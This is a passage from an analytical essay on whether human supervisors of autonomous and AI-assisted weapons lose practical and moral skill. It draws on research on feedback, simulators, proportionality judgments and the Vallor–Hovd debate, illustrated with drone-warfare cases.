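A biopsy shows whether a radiologist was right, and everyone on board notices a bad landing. But an army that kills a man on a road at night may have no way to go there and ask whether he was a fighter, a smuggler or a farmer. In the American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan that Güneysu describes, drone crews attacked groups of men whose behavior fitted a pattern associated with terrorism, without necessarily knowing who any of them were.

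Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call a learning environment *kind* if people get accurate and plentiful feedback on their judgments, and *wicked* if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Their example of a wicked environment is that of an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for detecting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Similarly, if a mistaken attack drives the victim's brothers to join the enemy, later intelligence about the family could make the attack seem correct.

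Suppose a supervisor approves 1,000 attacks and 1% of the approvals are wrong, which makes ten mistakes. If investigators, journalists or relatives bring one mistake in five to light, the supervisor has two corrections to learn from. A supervisor who counts only the known mistakes will also believe that 0.2% of the approvals were wrong, when the true figure is five times as high. (These numbers are invented.)

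The two corrected mistakes may not be typical of the ten. An attack on a wedding is much more likely to come to light than an attack on one man traveling alone, so the supervisor may learn to look out for crowds but keep misidentifying lone travelers. The supervisor learns even less from refusals, because the target walks away and usually nobody establishes who he was. More experience of the same sort doesn't supply the missing feedback. Hogarth and colleagues describe a similar gap for a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and never sees how the others would have done.

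With so few corrections, a commander would also find it hard to detect skill decay. If the supervisor's error rate doubled to 2%, the expected number of known mistakes would rise from two in the first 1,000 approvals to four in the next 1,000. Such small numbers vary a lot by chance, and the probability that the second thousand would produce no more known mistakes than the first is about 27%.

Supervisors can't rely on their own confidence either. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein describe how Kahneman, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein had spent their careers on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition,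 but they agreed that it deserves trust only where the environment is predictable enough and people have had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly say that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback.

Scarce feedback makes skill decay more likely in weapons supervision than in flying or medicine, because an experienced officer whose judgment worsens gets little correction. It also makes never-skilling among recruits more likely. The difference is one of degree, though, since a radiologist who clears a mammogram may not hear about the cancer that appears two years later, and an air defense crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft nearly always finds out.

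### Practice

A pilot can turn off the autopilot on a clear day, and an endoscopist can work without AI for a week, but a weapon supervisor can't approve a real killing for practice. Pilots can't practice everything on real flights either, since airlines don't stall aircraft with passengers on board. Still, an ordinary flight uses many of the skills that an emergency requires, while a weapon supervisor may work for months without making a decision about an attack.

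Simulators and exercises can supply much of what is missing. A simulator can replay recorded tracks with known answers and repeat a rare case twenty times in a morning. Exercises can add role-players who try to surrender, hide among civilians or send false radio messages. Hogarth and Soyer found that people who watched simulated outcomes one after another were quite accurate on probability questions that people usually get wrong.

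Some professionals' skills are also easier to teach than they look. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but could not explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases, identified the signs they were using, and built a course that taught new nurses to recognize them. An armed force could interview its best supervisors in the same way. But it would first need to know who they were, and it may have no equivalent of the blood tests that confirmed the nurses' judgments.

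A simulator can also teach bad habits if its cases differ from real ones. Suppose civilians make up a third of the targets in training but one in a hundred in operations. A trainee may at first refuse far too many real targets, then notice this and stop looking for civilians. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people tend to assume the situation where they use their knowledge will match the one where they learned it.

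Vallor has a different doubt about simulators. A simulator might teach a trainee to notice a child on a roof but not to care about the child, and her idea of virtue requires both. She also does not think that armies could make up the loss by giving ethics courses to the engineers who program the weapons, since reading about just war is not the same as practicing restraint. But she offers no evidence that simulated decisions fail to develop concern for other people, and real killing may not develop it either. The lack of real practice probably harms a supervisor's sense of what is at stake more than the ability to identify targets, which supervisors can practice cheaply and often in a simulator.

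### Enemies, secrecy and time pressure

Weather and tumors do not adapt to the people watching for them, but an enemy finds out what supervisors look for and hides or imitates it. A supervisor who has learned to recognize command vehicles by their antennas will do worse once the enemy removes the antennas. This isn't skill decay, because the supervisor hasn't forgotten anything. Hovd compares it to a champion cross-country skier of the 1970s who would lose today because skis and waxes have changed. Testing supervisors on old recordings would not reveal the problem.

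An active enemy might slow skill decay. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people kept checking an automatic routine when its reliability varied. An enemy who sometimes fools the machine gives the people supervising it a similar reason to keep checking.

Secrecy makes decay more likely by limiting what supervisors can learn from one another. Aviation investigators publish detailed reports, so a pilot in Chile can learn from a crash in Korea. Armed forces keep most records of mistaken attacks secret, so a supervisor may hear only about those made by their own unit.

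Time pressure makes any loss of skill matter more. Klein found that experienced fire commanders usually make good decisions quickly without comparing options. They think of one plausible action, imagine how it would turn out, and go ahead if they see no problem. They can do this because they have spent more than a decade learning how fires develop. A weapon supervisor without that kind of experience would have to reason the decision out, and might not have time. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with some of the Navy's most advanced technology, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The Navy responded by starting a research program on how people make decisions under stress.

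A supervisor who works too fast also gets little practice at judging. Güneysu cites the journalist Yuval Abraham's reporting on Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to select people in Gaza as targets. One of Abraham's sources said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that pace, a supervisor could make the 1,000 approvals in the earlier example in less than six hours, before anyone had investigated the first. At half an hour each, they would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and some corrections might arrive in time to help with later approvals.

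Pilots and doctors also share an interest with the people their mistakes would harm. A pilot is on the same aircraft as the passengers, and a doctor wants the patient to recover. Patients can complain, get a second opinion or sue. A weapon supervisor intends to harm the target, and someone killed by mistake can't object. Air defense crews share the danger with the troops they protect, but this gives them a reason to fire early rather than check again. Without a shared interest, supervisors may put less effort into checking and so get less practice at it.

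Outside regulators give pilots a further reason to stay in practice, such as the six-month limit for instrument flying. Armed forces mostly set their own standards for supervisors and decide whether a mistaken attack deserves an inquiry. Inquiries and Pentagon testers found fault with the training of Patriot crews, but the problem lasted for years. Weak regulation makes it easier for an armed force to leave skill decay unmeasured and uncorrected, though it doesn't directly cause the decay.

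### Judging whether an attack is justified

The studies of pilots and doctors tested perception, procedures and diagnosis. Weapon supervisors need these skills and also have to apply principles from the law and ethics of war. *Proportionality* rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Necessity* rules out more force than the military purpose requires. Doctors also weigh harm against benefit, but both usually fall on the same patient, who can refuse the treatment.

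Biggar (2023) argues in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* that proportionality is hard to reduce to a rule because the acceptable risk to civilians depends on how important the objective is, whether there is a safer way to achieve it, and what political consequences civilian deaths would have. He therefore thinks no fixed number of acceptable deaths, programmed into a weapon, could make its attacks proportionate.

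Even experts disagree about particular cases. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, asked people how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. The participants were 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The academics and officers understood the principle and took account of the relevant facts better than the public did, but neither group came close to agreeing on an answer. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

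This makes skill decay harder to measure. A tester can count how many friendly aircraft an operator mistook for enemies, but can't count wrong judgments of proportionality if experts don't agree on the right ones. The tester could still check whether officers respond to facts that ought to matter. Suppose an officer accepts five civilian deaths in an attack on a senior commander. If the officer also accepts five when the target is the commander's driver, or when the commander will be alone on an open road the next morning, the officer is ignoring a fact that matters, whatever the correct number is. An officer who made such distinctions when starting the job but not five years later would have lost some skill. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, a study of 331 legal experts, found that their judgments about targeted killings responded to relevant facts, which is some evidence that this kind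 of test could work.

Testers could also check consistency by presenting the same case twice, some months apart. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which a researcher built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians made diagnoses. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because the clinicians applied their own methods inconsistently. Growing inconsistency would be a sign of decay even where nobody knows the right answer.

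Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the disagreement that an attack should be judged more by the process that led to it and how the army investigated afterwards than by the exact number of deaths. An armed force could record, for instance, whether a supervisor asked who else was in the building. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which would make the commander's character and judgment central again.

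### Whether moral judgment fades like other skills

There are good reasons to expect moral judgment to fade without practice. It depends on noticing things, such as that the men on the screen are carrying a stretcher, and people get better at noticing through practice. The officers in Statman's experiment took account of relevant facts better than the public did, which suggests that military training or experience teaches something that a person could also lose. Pilots who stopped flying also got worse at recognizing abnormal situations, a skill closer to a weapon supervisor's work than steering is.

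On the other hand, people use moral judgment every day. An officer who hasn't approved an attack in five years has still had to be honest, keep promises and consider other people's interests, while a pilot who stops flying does nothing at home that resembles an instrument approach. Moral judgment also depends on what people care about, and people go on believing that killing children is wrong without having to keep deciding not to do it.

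Practice might make moral judgment worse, though it is unlikely to make a pilot worse at landing an aircraft. Vallor quotes Augustine, who wrote that war encourages cruelty and the desire to dominate, and a soldier who kills often may get used to it. If so, an officer who made fewer decisions about killing might keep better judgment. Vallor, following Augustine, instead concludes that this effect of war makes it more important for soldiers to cultivate compassion.

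Both sides may be right about different parts of the same decision. Supervisors probably still believe that civilians matter after years at a console. But they also have to recognize when a convoy is likely to be carrying civilians, estimate how far an explosion will reach, and remember what to ask before approving an attack. These abilities are more like the skills that pilots lost, so a supervisor could approve attacks that violate principles they still hold. This is an inference from other skills, though.

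### The critics of moral deskilling

Hovd disagrees with Vallor about where moral skill comes from. In 2015 she wrote that people can acquire military virtues such as courage and discipline only "in the actual practical context of war". Hovd replies that military courage would then have nothing to do with ordinary courage, which he finds implausible. Most soldiers see too little combat to form a habit from it, so their training must build on a character they already have. He also thinks Vallor's view would undermine civilian control of the military, because if only people who have been to war can judge how to fight one, it is hard to see how the US Congress could oversee an army.

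Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor also admires. Thompson was a helicopter pilot supporting the American operation in the Vietnamese village of Son My in March 1968, when soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the My Lai massacre. He landed between fleeing civilians and the advancing troops to protect them. Hovd notes that before the war Thompson had been a Boy Scout and active in his church, and that his family valued integrity and condemned racism in the American South. Hovd asks whether such a man would really be incapable of supervising autonomous weapons.

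Vallor can partly answer this, because her 2013 paper asks only for practice at the same or similar decisions, so experience outside war could count. Someone defending her could add, though she does not, that Thompson needed great courage to intervene but not much expertise to see that killing unarmed villagers was wrong. A good upbringing helps less in deciding whether six figures loading a truck at night are soldiers.

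Another case in Hovd's article can support either side. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was on a sniper team in Afghanistan in 2004 when a girl of five or six approached with some goats as a lookout for the Taliban. Scharre says that the law of war allowed them to shoot her, but that nobody on the team suggested it. They evidently did not need practice with such cases to know what to do. But they could see that she was a small child. An equally decent supervisor who saw only a symbol labeled as an enemy lookout might have approved the attack.

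The objection about civilian control also has an answer, though again it is not Vallor's. Congress can set rules and investigate failures without having the skill to judge a particular target in ten seconds, just as a hospital's board can oversee its surgeons without being able to perform surgery.

Hovd accepts that moral deskilling is a danger, but he expects it to come from changes in institutions. He sees no great harm in moving moral knowledge from individual soldiers into procedures and the design of equipment, as long as the institution keeps it. He worries about scale, because drones made air attacks cheaper and less risky for the side using them, so the United States could carry out many more. The Obama administration's lawyers argued that drones were not illegal in themselves and that American forces had long used airstrikes against enemy leaders. Hovd thinks this reasoning left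 out what it is like for a population to live under armed aircraft every day. Each attack might seem justified to the operator who carried it out, even if the whole campaign was not. Hovd therefore expects military leaders to lose moral skill before operators do.

If he is right, an armed force could test its supervisors every year, find no skill decay, and still be losing its judgment about the use of force. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, identifies another danger, that commanders will use AI as an excuse to give up their role. Such tests would miss this too, because these commanders still have the ability to decide, at least at first. They may lose it later if Vallor is right about practice.

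In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, Guha and Galliott (2023) agree that the question is important but doubt that deskilling is the right concept for studying it. They also object that writers on the subject confuse the "warrior" with the "soldier" and rely on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons. The distinction matters because a person can do a soldier's job competently without the ideals of personal courage and honor that "warrior" suggests. Automation could therefore threaten those ideals without making soldiers worse at deciding whom to attack.

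Güneysu defends Vallor's prediction as more than speculation, because researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, such as nursing. This is only partly convincing, since the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed and even the clearer losses of skill among pilots did not involve moral judgment. Still, the worry is partly about existing weapons, as soldiers have supervised the Patriot missile system for more than forty years.

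Güneysu also believes that early signs of moral deskilling are visible among Israeli soldiers in Gaza, who he says have lacked restraint and ridiculed the dead. But he attributes some of this conduct to the army's culture, its rules of engagement and the great inequality between the two sides, and calls for more research on how much AI contributed. Nobody can separate these causes without a measure of the soldiers' judgment before they used AI systems.

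### Distance, time and recorded video

Working far from the battlefield could improve a supervisor's judgment. Biggar argues that drone pilots are less likely than soldiers in combat to let pain, fear or anger distort their decisions. They can be cautious because waiting does not put their own lives at risk, and they gain experience in making decisions over time. They need less physical courage and more prudence, so he calls them "differently skilled, not de-skilled". He also cites Scharre's observation that a drone's camera can bring the pilot face to face with the target, which Biggar expects to make pilots more reluctant to kill.

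Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, agree that soldiers at less risk are better placed to think, and conclude that armies should judge their mistakes more strictly. They reject the view that virtues such as mercy no longer matter in remote warfare. Their main evidence comes from Ukraine. In 2023 Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript whom drones had been chasing through his trenches, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The Ukrainian drone pilots suspected a trick but held back, and one of them later said, "I still felt sorry for him." After a short discussion, their officers ordered them to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to Ukrainian positions.

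The incident shows that a person can feel mercy through a screen and act on it. One case doesn't show how often pilots do so, and reporters cover a surrender to a drone partly because it is unusual. The incident is also poor evidence about supervision, because the pilots were flying the drones and could see Anitin's gestures. Biggar's argument has the same weakness. A defender of Vallor could point out that drone pilots gain experience in deciding because they still decide, whereas a supervisor of autonomous weapons mostly watches a machine decide. Güneysu replies to Biggar that being "differently skilled" can simply mean doing work that requires less skill.

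Rebera and Wood recognize that working with AI requires new abilities. Soldiers have to know where a system is unreliable, check its estimates of civilian harm, and avoid trusting its data more than a warning from a junior colleague. Learning these abilities would be reskilling, but armies may not be good at teaching them. Rebera and Wood quote an earlier judgment that military educators "tend to be poor at instilling" practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation and decide well.

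*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will behave better than people because they have no emotions. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, the paper argues that such weapons repeat and intensify the moral problems of earlier systematic killing and weaken restraints on force. It cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's fear that organizations would use people as "cogs and levers and rods". The Anitin case gives the argument some support, because pity is an emotion, and a pilot without emotions might have had less reason to wait.

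American drone attacks also show that more observers and more time do not guarantee good decisions. Güneysu notes that several people usually watched the same video during signature strikes, some from other locations, where a mistaken colleague would have had less influence on them. US forces still attacked weddings and other peaceful gatherings. Whether distance helps also depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to give supervisors longer to consider each target or to assign them more targets.

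Recorded video could supply some of the feedback that supervisors lack. It can show that a child was visible for ten seconds before the attack, or that the men targeted had put down what they were carrying, but it can't prove who a dead man was. An instructor could review the recording with the supervisor the next day and later show it to trainees, stopping it before the decision. As with pilots' flight data, using the recordings to punish people could discourage them from intervening.
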